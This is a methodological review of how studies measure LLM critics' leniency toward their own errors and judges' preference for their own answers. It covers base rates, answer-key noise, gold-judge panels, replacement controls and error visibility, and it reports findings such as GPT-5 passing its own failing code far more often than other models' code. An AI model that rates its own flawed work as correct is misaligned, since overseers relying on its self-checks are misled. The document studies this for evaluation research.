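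Balanced accuracy can also hide large differences in leniency. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B two different prompts for reviewing its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Changing a yes/no answer means rejecting it, so the repair and damage rates can be read as rejection rates for wrong and right answers. When they asked the question again, the model rejected 29.8% of its wrong answers and 14.0% of its right ones. When they told it to look for errors, it rejected 62.3% and 45.4%. Balanced accuracy is nearly the same for the two prompts, at 57.9% and 58.5%, but the model's accuracy, initially 62.3%, would rise by 2.5 points with the first and fall by 4.8 with the second. A comparison of self-critique and cross-critique should therefore report the two error rates as well as their average.

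### Equal base rates with different errors

Researchers can equalise the base rate by choosing as many wrong answers as right ones from each generator, as Luo and colleagues did. This removes the distortions in the last table, but the generators' wrong answers may still differ in how easy they are to detect. Suppose a critic accepts 10% of careless slips and 60% of plausible misconceptions. If four-fifths of a weak generator's errors are slips and the rest are misconceptions, the critic accepts 20% of its wrong answers. If those proportions are reversed for a strong generator, the critic accepts 50%. Even with a base rate of 50% for both generators, the critic's balanced accuracy will be 15 points lower on the strong one's answers, provided it accepts right answers from both at the same rate.

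*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that stronger generators make errors that are harder for critics to identify, and that critics recognised right answers more reliably on easier problems. Both false acceptance and false rejection rates can therefore differ between conditions. A false acceptance rate is independent of the base rate of errors only in the sense that adding more errors of the same kind doesn't change it.

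Some strong models may also correct their easier errors before anyone asks for a critique. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models, 73% from DeepSeek models, and only 1–2% from Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. If this checking works, it lowers the base rate of errors, and the errors that remain are ones the model has already missed once. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is why further self-critique adds so little for the models that already check their work. Choosing equal numbers of right and wrong answers would not fix the problem, because the easier errors would still be missing from the wrong answers.

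### Too few errors to measure

Conditional rates can be imprecise because only the wrong answers count towards the false acceptance rate. A model that gets 94.3% of 350 questions right makes 20 errors. If it detects 10 of them in self-critique, the detection rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. This result would be compatible with both a large own-error effect and no effect if the detection rate on other models' errors were a well-measured 65%. Mistakes in the answer key also distort the rate more when there are so few real errors.

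That interval comes from Wilson's method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends for small tests, along with Bayesian intervals. The usual method treats the measured rate as normally distributed and can fail badly when there are few data points. For example, if a critic catches five out of five errors, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty, while Wilson's runs from about 57% to 100%.

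For an 80% chance of finding a difference between detection rates of 50% and 60%, a study would need about 385 errors in each condition. A generator that is right 94.3% of the time would have to answer more than 6,700 questions to make that many errors. Having it critique the same 20 errors many times would show how consistent its verdicts are, but would add no new errors.

Jin and colleagues found the own-error effect in all six models in a test with 20,394 wrong answers. They then tested whether models also favour their own right answers, using a smaller set of 1,200 answers, half of them wrong, or about 100 wrong answers per generator. Averaged over the six models, the preference for a model's own answers was 7.1 points stronger when the answers were wrong, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 12.0. The results for single models were much less certain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the estimate was 0.8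 points, with an interval from −12.7 to 14.3. These intervals are wide partly because the test compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty.

The large sample was possible because the models were often wrong, with initial accuracy in the five-round loop averaging 41.2%. An own-error effect is thus easiest to measure in the least accurate generators, and a precise estimate for them may not hold for a model that makes one mistake in twenty. Researchers can collect enough errors from such a model by using harder questions, but those errors may differ in kind from the ones it makes in ordinary use.

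## Missing and imperfect answer keys

To score a critique of a wrong answer, a researcher needs to know that the answer is wrong, where it goes wrong, and whether the critique names the real flaw. Most datasets supply just the correct final answer, which establishes only the first of these. A few, such as ProcessBench and PRM800K, also include human labels for the first faulty step.

Checking only the final answer can also label a solution correct when its reasoning is flawed. One problem in Tang and colleagues' paper asks how many digits 1/2¹⁰ has after the decimal point when written as a decimal. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a very small model, reached the correct answer, 10, by "multiplying the base by the number of digits in the base", which makes no sense. Verdict-based scoring would count a critic's objection to this solution as a false rejection. RealCritic takes its correct solutions from the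 weakest model that succeeded, so its cross-critique set probably contains many like this one, while a strong model's own correct solutions should include fewer. Applying verdict-based scoring to both sets could therefore make the critic seem to reject correct solutions more often in cross-critique just because it noticed real flaws in them.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Tang and colleagues checked how well verdicts reflect the quality of critiques. They took 100 mathematics problems and their solutions from Lin and colleagues' CriticBench, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique the solutions, and asked graduate students in science and engineering to grade the critiques. The results, as percentages of all critiques, were:

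| Verdict | High-quality critiques | Low-quality critiques | All critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the key | 55.3 | 26.0 | 81.3 |
| Doesn't match the key | 14.6 | 4.1 | 18.7 |
| Either | 69.9 | 30.1 | 100.0 |

Verdict-based scoring would pass 81.3% of the critiques. Low-quality critiques that pass make up 26.0% of all critiques, or 32% of those that pass (26.0 / 81.3). They typically reject a wrong solution without finding its error, or accept a correct solution while claiming that one of its steps is wrong.

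In the table, 30.1% of all critiques were low quality, and 86% of those (26.0 / 30.1) were classified as high quality. The paper's introduction describes this result differently, as about 30% of low-quality critiques being classified as high quality. The table's percentages can't come from exactly 100 critiques, though they would all fit a total of 123.

The row for verdicts that don't match needs more caution, because the students graded a critique with a wrong verdict as low quality only if its analysis contradicted the verdict. A critic that approved every step of a wrong solution and then called it correct was consistent, so its critique counted as high quality. This probably explains most of the 14.6%, and it means 69.9% overstates how many critiques were useful.

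All of these solutions came from other models, so the check can't show whether lucky verdicts are more common in self-critique. If they are, verdict-based scoring could miss a difference between the two conditions. Suppose a critic rejects 60% of wrong answers, whether its own or other models'. Among the wrong answers it rejects, it identifies the real flaw in 80% of other models' answers but only 40% of its own. Its false acceptance rate is then 40% in both conditions, even though it finds the flaw in 48% of other models' wrong answers and only 24% of its own.

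### Corrections that don't come from the critique

Correction-based scoring partly addresses this, because a critic that rejects an answer for a bad reason will often fail to correct it. But a critic can also ignore the answer, solve the problem from scratch, and get credit for a repair, so the score measures a mixture of critique and problem-solving.

Tang and colleagues designed their prompt to prevent this. The critic has to examine the solution step by step, stop at the first error, explain it, keep the earlier steps, and continue from there to a new answer. They also used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to check for critics that solved the problem before critiquing the solution, or that pointed out an error and then bypassed it with their own solution. Human reviewers found that 98 of 100 critiques followed the required format, so Tang and colleagues did not make the check compulsory in the benchmark.

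Readers can't tell from the format where a correction came from, because the critic is told to recalculate and can present an answer it worked out itself as a list of comments on the student's steps.

Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show how much this could matter. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 82.5% of the questions before self-critique and the same share after it. In cross-critique, half of the solutions were right to begin with and 71.6% were right afterward, a gain of 21.6 points.

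Now imagine a critic that evaluates nothing. It keeps a third of the solutions at random and replaces the others with the answers it would have given anyway. In cross-critique it ends up with

⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 82.5% = 71.7%.

In self-critique, the hypothetical critic replaces its answers with the same answers and stays at 82.5%. Tang and colleagues also tested Qwen on a set of only wrong solutions, where it reached 51.1% on MATH. The hypothetical critic would reach about 55% on that set, or somewhat less if other models tend to fail on questions that Qwen finds hard.

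Qwen probably didn't behave this way, and the imitation fails on some other datasets. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 26.8% of Qwen's answers were correct after cross-critique, below both the 50% that were correct in the set it was given and the 38.9% it could solve alone. But the MATH scores can't rule out that the whole gap came from problem-solving.

The example assumes that a model repeats its own answers exactly. That is plausible here because Tang and colleagues ran every model except o1-mini at temperature 0, which removes random variation from the output, although the prompts for solving and critiquing differ. Random variation would shrink the asymmetry without removing it. Suppose a model solves four-fifths of questions 95% of the time and the rest 20% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 80%. Most of its wrong answers are to the hard questions, so a second attempt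 at the questions it got wrong succeeds only 35% of the time. If another model's errors are equally common on both kinds of question, the first model solves the questions that model got wrong 80% of the time. A critic that never reads the answers and just solves each question again would therefore repair 35% of its own errors and 80% of the other model's.

Researchers could test whether critique helps beyond re-solving by having the critic solve the same questions again without seeing any answer. If its repair rate on other models' errors is no higher than its success rate on those fresh attempts, the critique has added nothing that shows up in the score. The success rate must be calculated separately for self-critique and cross-model critique, using only the questions whose wrong answers count toward the repair rate in that condition, because the critic's overall accuracy would be too high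 a standard for its own errors.

### Critics that see a correct solution

Another way to direct a critic towards the real flaw is to show it a correct solution. Tang, Li and colleagues did this in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) to create training data for a critic. They report that without a reference solution, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tended towards "rubber-stamping", approving wrong steps without understanding the mathematics. With a reference, it first listed the main ideas of the correct solution and then used them to check the solution it was critiquing.

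Their evidence for rubber-stamping consists of preliminary experiments and examples. They don't report how often the critic accepted wrong solutions with and without a reference, but they did compare the trained models. The original Qwen averaged 53.0% correct answers after critique and correction, compared with about 55.1% after training on critiques written without a reference and 58.3% after training on critiques written with one.

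A reference solution makes the critic's task much easier, because spotting a difference between two solutions is simpler than finding an error unaided. It may also remove the blind spots that self-critique is supposed to reveal, since a model that would repeat its mistake if it solved the question again now has a correct solution that contradicts it. A small gap between self-critique and cross-model critique with references is therefore weak evidence of how the same model judges its own work without them. If only one condition includes references, the two scores cannot be compared.

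A critic that sees the reference can also reach a verdict just by comparing final answers. Tang and colleagues found critiques that approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it didn't match the reference. Verdict-based scoring would give such a critique full credit, and so would correction-based scoring if the critic copied the reference's answer. To remove these critiques from the training data, Tang and colleagues had Qwen judge each correction without the reference and kept only those it judged entirely right. Because Qwen also wrote the corrections, this filter is a form of self-critique and may miss errors that Qwen can't detect in its own work.

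After training, the critic works without references. On RealCritic, it did 10.3 points better than the original Qwen when all the solutions were wrong, 4.4 points better when half were wrong, and only 1.2 points better on the original Qwen's own solutions. Part of this decline is a base-rate effect. If training had raised the repair rate by 10.3 points everywhere and left the damage rate alone, the gain would be about 5.2 points when half the solutions were wrong and about 3.7 points on Qwen's own solutions, roughly 36% of which were wrong. The first prediction is close to the actual gain, but the second is three times too high, so training seems to have helped less with Qwen's own errors. Those errors may be harder for any critic to spot, or the trained critic may still miss the same errors as the model it was built from.

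### Mistakes in the key

In the cases so far, the key has at least had the right final answer. Even a few wrong answers in the key can create a gap between conditions with different base rates.

Suppose a critic accepts 30% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, regardless of who wrote them. It reviews 1,000 of its own answers, of which 5% are wrong, and 1,000 answers by other models, of which 50% are wrong. The answer key mislabels 2% of the answers, with the errors spread evenly over right and wrong ones.

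| | Own answers (5% wrong) | Other models' answers (50% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the key marks wrong | 49 | 490 |
| Right answers that the key marks wrong | 19 | 10 |
| Total that the key marks wrong | 68 | 500 |
| Accepted by the critic | 32.75 | 156.5 |
| Measured false acceptance rate | 48.2% | 31.3% |

The critic appears to be 17 points more lenient with its own errors, although it treats both sets identically. More than a quarter of its supposed errors are right answers, and it correctly accepts nearly all of them. In general, if p is the share of right answers, e the share of mistaken labels, a the true false acceptance rate and f the true false rejection rate, then

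measured false acceptance rate = [(1 − p)(1 − e)a + pe(1 − f)] / [(1 − p)(1 − e) + pe].

The second term in the numerator matters more as wrong answers become rarer. Balanced accuracy doesn't solve the problem. This critic's true balanced accuracy is 82.5% in both conditions, but the measured values are 73.4% for the critic's own answers and 81.2% for the others.

When a strong model reviews its own work, a few bad labels can look like an own-error effect. Correcting them takes little work because there are few answers to check. In this example, someone who reviewed the 68 answers that the key marks wrong would find the 19 mistaken labels, and correcting those would bring the measured rate back to 30%.

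### Other models as the key

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer key, so researchers often use other models' judgements instead. These judgements introduce more label errors, which are unlikely to be random.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a "gold judge" method for measuring self-preference. The method applies to preference voting, in which a model chooses the better of two responses, not to critique. The score is the share of comparisons in which a model prefers its own response, minus the share in which a majority of three outside models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) prefers that response.

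One of their comparisons shows why a reference is useful. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own responses to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's responses 50.0% of the time. The gold judges preferred Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, so by their standard Qwen slightly underrated its own responses. Without the gold judges, the difference between the two models' preferences would look like mild self-preference by Qwen.

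Whether the gold judges are accurate enough depends on the measure. On 100 pairs of responses, they preferred the stronger model's response 66% of the time and human annotators did so 63% of the time, but the judges and annotators agreed on only 74 pairs. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall preference rate but not in a false acceptance rate. If the key in the previous example had 26% of its labels wrong, the measured false acceptance rate would be about 87% for the critic's own answers and 47% for the others. Some of the disagreements may have been the annotators' mistakes, but Chen and colleagues' reference would still be far too noisy for measuring false acceptance rates.

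A gold reference also doesn't separate self-preference from poor judgement. A model that votes at random chooses its own response half the time, so it seems strongly biased whenever its responses are much worse than its opponent's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this using Chen and colleagues' published data. They took the cases where the gold judges preferred the opponent, replaced the model's own response with another model's equally unsuccessful one, and had the model vote again. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which Chen and colleagues had scored at 41.7 points of bias, favoured its own inferior responses with a probability of 49.8% and favoured the replacements just as much. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 11.9 of the original 22.3 points of bias remained.

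The equivalent for critique is to check the verdicts against a reference and measure the self-other gap in false acceptance rates. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did both with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria for a good or bad response. Twelve models wrote responses, and each then judged whether its own and the others' responses met each criterion. This is closer to critique than preference voting, because the critic examines one response at a time and gives a verdict on each criterion.

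HealthBench has no key for these verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority vote of a panel of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-oss-120B and the largest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in the study. They subtracted the panel's score for each generator from each critic's score, then removed the critic's average leniency towards all twelve generators. After these adjustments, GPT-5 gave itself 4.63 points more than the panel did on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 4.13 to 5.16. By the same measure, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.90 points, but GPT-oss-120B and the two larger Gemma models underrated themselves by one or two points.

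Pombal and colleagues argue that their panel understates the bias because it includes a member of every critic's family. If GPT-oss-120B overlooks the same faults in GPT-5's responses as GPT-5 does, its vote moves the panel towards GPT-5's verdict, and some of GPT-5's false acceptances no longer count as errors. The results for the two OpenAI models support this, since their measured bias rose when each critic's family was left out of the panel. With the full panel, GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to pass a failed criterion in its own responses as in those of unrelated models, and this ratio rose to 1.67 without its family. For GPT-oss-120B, which was itself on the full panel, the ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26. The ratios for the other models hardly changed.

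Removing one family doesn't make the panel independent. Pombal and colleagues measured shared errors on tasks that a program can check, using only requirements that every generator had failed. The right verdict was always "failed", so models could agree more than chance predicts only by making the same mistakes. Agreement among the largest models of the five families was 0.31 on instruction-following and 0.15 on code, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

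Pombal and colleagues' argument leaves out an error in the other direction. GPT-5 was the best generator by the panel's own scores, and a panel of weaker models may fail some of its good responses. GPT-5 is then counted as lenient when it rightly passes them. The panel found 12,054 failed criteria in GPT-5's responses and an average of about 20,100 in each unrelated model's, so the same number of mistaken failures would affect GPT-5's rate for itself more than its rates for the unrelated models, as in the label-noise example.

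Relatively few errors by the panel could explain this gap. GPT-5 passed 8.3% of the criteria that the panel failed in GPT-5's own responses and 5.4% of those it failed in other models' responses. Suppose the panel wrongly failed about 1,000 criteria for each generator, less than 3% of those that GPT-5's responses met, and GPT-5 passed 88% of these wrongly failed criteria. Its actual false acceptance rate could then be about 1% for both its own and other models' responses.

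Another test by Pombal and colleagues makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. They compared GPT-5 with one other generator at a time, using only criteria that the panel judged both models' responses to have failed, so each had the same number of failures. GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass its own response as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 1.44 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. However, GPT-5's responses may actually have met more of these criteria than the other two models' did. Doctors could review the cases that the panel failed and GPT-5 passed, in its own responses and in other models', to determine how many of GPT-5's apparent false acceptances were the panel's mistakes.

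## Harder questions and less visible errors

Even with a perfect answer key, a critic's own wrong answers are a biased sample of wrong answers. They all come from questions the critic failed, and a critic that can't solve a question may be bad at judging anyone's answer to it. They also come from a single generator, and if that generator is strong, its mistakes may be hard for any critic to see. Comparing two wrong answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but one answer's error may still be easier to spot than the other's.

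### A gap without an own-error effect

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A gets 200 wrong and B gets 240 wrong, including 120 that both get wrong. As a critic, each model accepts 60% of wrong answers to questions it got wrong itself and 20% of wrong answers to questions it got right, whichever model wrote the answer.

A accepts 60% of its own errors, since it failed all of those questions. B gave 240 wrong answers, 120 to questions A failed and 120 to questions A solved. A accepts 72 of the first group and 24 of the second, for a total of 96, or 40%. The same calculation for B completes the table of false acceptance rates.

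| Critic | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | **60%** | 40% |
| B | 44% | **60%** |

Both models seem lenient with their own errors, by an average of 18 points, whether the table is compared across rows or down columns. A complete table of critics and generators therefore doesn't solve this problem. A regression that gave each critic its own leniency and each error its own plausibility wouldn't solve it either, because a critic's skill here varies by question and its own errors all fall on the questions where that skill is lowest. The gap disappears if the comparison uses only the 120 questions that both models failed, where each critic accepts 60% of each model's answers.

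The gap matters when choosing a reviewer for A, because B would catch more of A's errors. But it is misleading as evidence that A is especially bad at spotting its own mistakes, since A would do equally badly at spotting any other wrong answer to those questions.

### Larger critics and larger generators

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI studied error visibility in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using models that are now long out of date. They trained five models of different capability to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. All five learned both tasks from the same human demonstrations. The researchers then had each model critique summaries from all five, including its own, and human labellers judged whether the critiques were helpful. Because the critics had to write a critique even if a summary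 was perfect, the main comparison uses only summaries in which a labeller had found a flaw.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were harder to critique, even when those summaries had known flaws. Self-critique still improved with size because the models' skill at critiquing grew faster than the subtlety of their errors.

Invented rates of helpful critiques show why this matters for claims about self-critique and scale:

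| Critic | Small model's flawed answers | Large model's flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | **40%** | 25% |
| Large model | 70% | **55%** |

The large critic scores 30 points higher than the small one on both sets of answers, and both critics score 15 points lower on the large model's answers because their flaws are harder to find. There is no own-error effect. Yet the large model does 15 points worse on its own answers than on the small model's, while the small model does 15 points better on its own. Someone who compared only these two gaps might conclude that models become blind to their own mistakes as they grow. Someone who compared only the models' scores on their own answers, 40% and 55%, would see half of the real improvement in critique. Harder-to-find flaws could also explain Lu and colleagues' finding that better problem-solvers accept a larger share of their own wrong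 answers.

Saunders and colleagues say their training data contained more critiques of larger models' outputs, though they expect this had little effect. They also tested self-critique on four tasks that a program could mark, such as adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. Improvement with scale was less clear on these tasks, and they saw no strong reason to think it was a general rule.

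The main comparison also depends on which flaws the labellers noticed. In another experiment, with longer passages, labellers found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when they could also read the model's critiques. The labellers must therefore have missed flaws in some summaries that seemed perfect, probably the least visible ones. If larger models produce more such flaws, the comparison understates how much harder their errors are to find.

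### When a model deserves its own vote

In preference voting, a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with answer keys to separate deserved votes from undeserved ones. This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who introduced the gold judges. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families acted as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of a fixed set of seven other models on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and MBPP+ (short Python tasks). The judges saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie.

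Models that solved more problems also voted for their own answers more often. This preference was largely justified, since better solvers were also better at picking the correct answer when exactly one of the two was correct. The correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own MATH500 answer from such a pair, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time.

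That figure doesn't show that Qwen judged well, because it depends on how often Qwen's answer was right to begin with. Let q be the share of these pairs in which the judge's own answer is right, l the chance that it votes for its own answer when that is right, and h the chance that it does so when its answer is wrong. Then

deserved share of self-votes = ql / [ql + (1 − q)h].

Chen and colleagues report that h was 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. If we ignore that they average over seven opponents, a deserved share of 96.57% then requires q to be at least about 96%. A judge that always voted for itself, without reading either answer, would also have a deserved share of about 96%.

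The 86% is the more worrying result. Stronger models tended to vote for themselves more often when they were wrong and the other model was right, although the trend was weaker on the Python tasks. Chen and colleagues compare the 86% with Qwen's overall rate of self-votes, 55%, but that rate includes questions that both models got right, where a tie is a sensible verdict. It would be better to compare the 86% with how Qwen votes when another model has given a wrong answer to the same question. A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, and it may not recognise the right answer to them regardless of which model wrote the wrong one.

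### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues made this comparison. Their work with the gold judges' data was part of a larger study that reproduced the experiments of four earlier papers, including Chen and colleagues' work with answer keys, and covered 37,448 pairs of answers. The method has four steps:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is wrong and a reference model's answer is right. For tasks without an answer key, use questions on which outside models preferred the reference answer.
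2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and average the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find other models that also lost to the reference answer on this question. Put their answers in place of the judge's, against the same reference answer, and average the probability that the judge votes for the replacement.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2, and average the difference over all the questions.

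If the judge votes for its own wrong answers only because it can't solve these questions, it should vote for the replacements just as often, and the difference should be about zero. The judge here votes between two answers, but the same control would work for critiques of single answers.

Two judges gave very different results on MATH500. Roytburg and colleagues report the rate for the judge's own answers and the difference between that rate and the replacement rate. The replacement rates here are calculated from those two figures.

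| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answers | Votes for replacements | Difference | Number of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |

Llama voted slightly more often for other models' wrong answers than for its own. Qwen kept a clear preference, but the evidence comes from only 20 wrong answers. (The 54.1% may be lower than Chen and colleagues' 86% partly because it averages probabilities. Chen and colleagues count verdicts, and a win in one order with a tie in the other counts as a win.)

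Qwen2.5-72B's results against Mistral-7B show how much the question itself can matter. On the MATH500 problems that Mistral solved and Qwen failed, Qwen voted for its own wrong answer with a probability of 99.6%, and for the replacements with a probability of 94.7%. It was almost always wrong about these few problems, whoever had written the wrong answer, so the 99.6% doesn't by itself show extreme bias. Because the probability for the replacements was already so close to 100%, the method also had little room to detect any extra preference for Qwen's own answers.

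Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty on questions they had failed, but the judges differed widely. On MATH500 the average reduction was 98.8%, although Qwen2.5-72B kept 37% of its original self-preference. A judge that favours the replacements has a reduction above 100%, such as Llama-3.1-8B's 114.3%, which offsets another judge's remaining bias in the average.

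The abstract also reports that 51% of "examples" from earlier findings remain statistically significant. This figure fits the main results, in which 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset show a significant preference for the judge's own answers. It can't refer to the 37,448 pairs, because the test applies to a judge's average over many questions. Significance also depends on the number of wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's 1.0-point difference on the Python tasks is significant, with 107 wrong answers, but Qwen2.5-7B's 9.4-point difference on MATH500 just misses the threshold, with 29.

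The same control also changes how to interpret Chen and colleagues' finding that judges vote for their own wrong answers less often if they reason before voting. Reasoning may just help a judge solve the problem, in which case the replacements would lose votes too. When Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason first, the results were mixed. Qwen2.5-14B's difference on MATH500 was −2.8 points without reasoning and +18.4 with it. However, the first figure comes from 28 wrong answers and the second from 122, so they may not describe the same problems.

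### Wrong answers that are easier to reject

The replacement answers are also wrong, but they may be more or less convincing than the judge's own wrong answers. Many of a strong judge's replacements will come from weaker models, whose mistakes are likely to be easier to see. The judge would then prefer its own wrong answers even if authorship were hidden and there were no own-error effect. A weak judge's replacements will often come from stronger models, which would push its difference below zero. The results broadly follow this pattern. The largest positive differences are among the larger Qwen and Llama models, and many of the negative ones are among smaller models.

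The news summaries may be an extreme case. GPT-4 voted for the replacements more often than for its own losing summaries, by 17.8 points on one dataset and 22.8 on the other. The replacements came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4. These summaries too had lost to the reference, but they may still have been better than GPT-4's.

Roytburg and colleagues discuss this weakness and test for it. Across judges and datasets, a judge's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of the models that supplied its replacements. That is reassuring on average, but the strongest judges could still have weaker replacements. A more direct test used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy as replacements, and another used only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge. The table gives the differences in points, averaged over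 MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | All replacements | Two closest models | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (3.8) | +7.9 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +3.9 (3.9) | +11.8 (2.4) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +2.1 (3.2) | +13.5 (2.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.6 (1.5) | −3.8 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.1) |

Roytburg and colleagues take these checks as support for their main method because the results mostly point the same way. However, when the replacements come from models of similar accuracy, all four differences are closer to zero, and Qwen2.5-32B's is only one standard error above it. Error visibility may therefore explain part of the preference that remained after the original control. The last column is stronger evidence that something else also contributes to the three large judges' preference, because both answers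 there reach the same conclusion, so neither conclusion can be more obviously wrong. The stronger model's reasoning may still be more persuasive.

### Grouping errors by how well critics judge them

Pombal and colleagues instead studied error visibility with critics that judge one answer at a time. Besides HealthBench, they used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden unit tests. For each test, a critic predicted whether a model's program would pass. Running the program gives the correct verdict, so no panel of models is needed. The analysis covers 177 problems with 5,685 tests, and the same twelve models wrote and judged the programs.

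As on HealthBench, the ratio is a critic's false acceptance rate for its own programs divided by its average false acceptance rate for programs by models outside its family.

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed (38.0%), but an average of 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of 20.15. The table compares GPT-5 with four other critics.

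| Critic | Own failed tests accepted | Unrelated models' failed tests accepted | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | +36.1 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | +16.6 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | +13.0 | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | +19.9 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 |

Llama 4 Maverick's gap in points is larger than GPT-oss-120B's, but its ratio is less than a quarter as large. The ratio's denominator is the rate at which a critic accepts other models' errors, so when that rate is low, a modest increase for the critic's own errors produces a large ratio. For example, an extra 10 points raises a 2% acceptance rate to 12%, a ratio of 6, but raises a 50% rate to 60%, a ratio of 1.2. Maverick's ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.73 even if it had accepted all its own errors. GPT-5 is unusual on either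 measure, but "20 times as likely" makes it look much further from Maverick than the difference in points does.

GPT-5 also wrote the best programs, so its remaining errors may have been the hardest to find. Pombal and colleagues tested this by averaging the accuracy of all twelve critics' verdicts on each program. Programs on which the critics averaged below 70% contained 65.3% of GPT-5's failed tests, compared with 19.0% of the failed tests of Gemma 3 4B, the weakest generator. This matches what Saunders and colleagues saw in the much older models.

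They then calculated the ratios separately for programs of similar difficulty, with lower average accuracy indicating harder programs:

| Critics' average accuracy | GPT-5's ratio | GPT-oss-120B's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All programs | 20.15 | 5.97 |
| 50–60% | 13.74 | 1.13 |
| 60–70% | 14.66 | 1.98 |
| 70–80% | 7.36 | 3.98 |
| 80–90% | 0.00 | 7.35 |

GPT-5's ratio falls in every group but stays far above 1 in all except the easiest, where the model caught all of its own failures. Visibility as measured here therefore explains only part of GPT-5's gap.

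The size of GPT-oss-120B's gap doesn't change steadily with difficulty. Its ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.84) in the hardest group of the main analysis, which on its own suggests that difficulty could explain the whole gap. However, the full results also include 29 programs on which the critics averaged between 40% and 50%, and there the ratio was 8.36 (95% interval 5.69 to 13.81). These two intervals don't overlap, but some groups contain so few programs that one or two could determine the result.

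The average used to group the programs also includes the verdicts of the critic under test. One critic out of twelve can move this average by up to 8.3 points, almost the width of a group. If GPT-5 wrongly passes the failed tests in one of its programs, it may push the program into a harder group. This leaves fewer of its false acceptances among the easy programs and could help explain the zero there. Averaging only the other eleven critics would avoid this problem.

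Pombal and colleagues also repeated their one-to-one comparisons of GPT-5 with other generators, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. This controls for the difficulty of the problem and the test, as in the example of models A and B. GPT-5 was still 5.45 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.33 times as likely as Qwen 3 235B's. So GPT-5 isn't simply bad at judging any program for the problems it failed. But this comparison treats all failures as equal, whether a program has a subtle oversight or crashes at once.

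These ratios are also less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. Each problem has about 32 tests, so GPT-5's 337 failed tests amount to about ten problems' worth. If GPT-5 misreads a problem and both writes and judges its program by that misreading, it may wrongly pass dozens of tests because of one mistake. The confidence intervals come from resampling individual verdicts, which treats those tests as independent evidence. Resampling whole problems would probably give wider intervals.

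### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Roytburg and colleagues find that about 90% of self-preference disappears with a proper control, while Pombal and colleagues find that a critic can be many times as lenient with its own errors even after several controls. Part of the contrast comes from how they report their results. If a judge accepts a share s of its own wrong answers and a share k of the comparison answers, Pombal and colleagues report s/k. The share of self-preference that remains in Roytburg and colleagues' method is

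(s − k)/s = 1 − k/s,

or 1 minus the inverse of the ratio. A remaining share of 10.4% therefore corresponds to a ratio of about 1.12.

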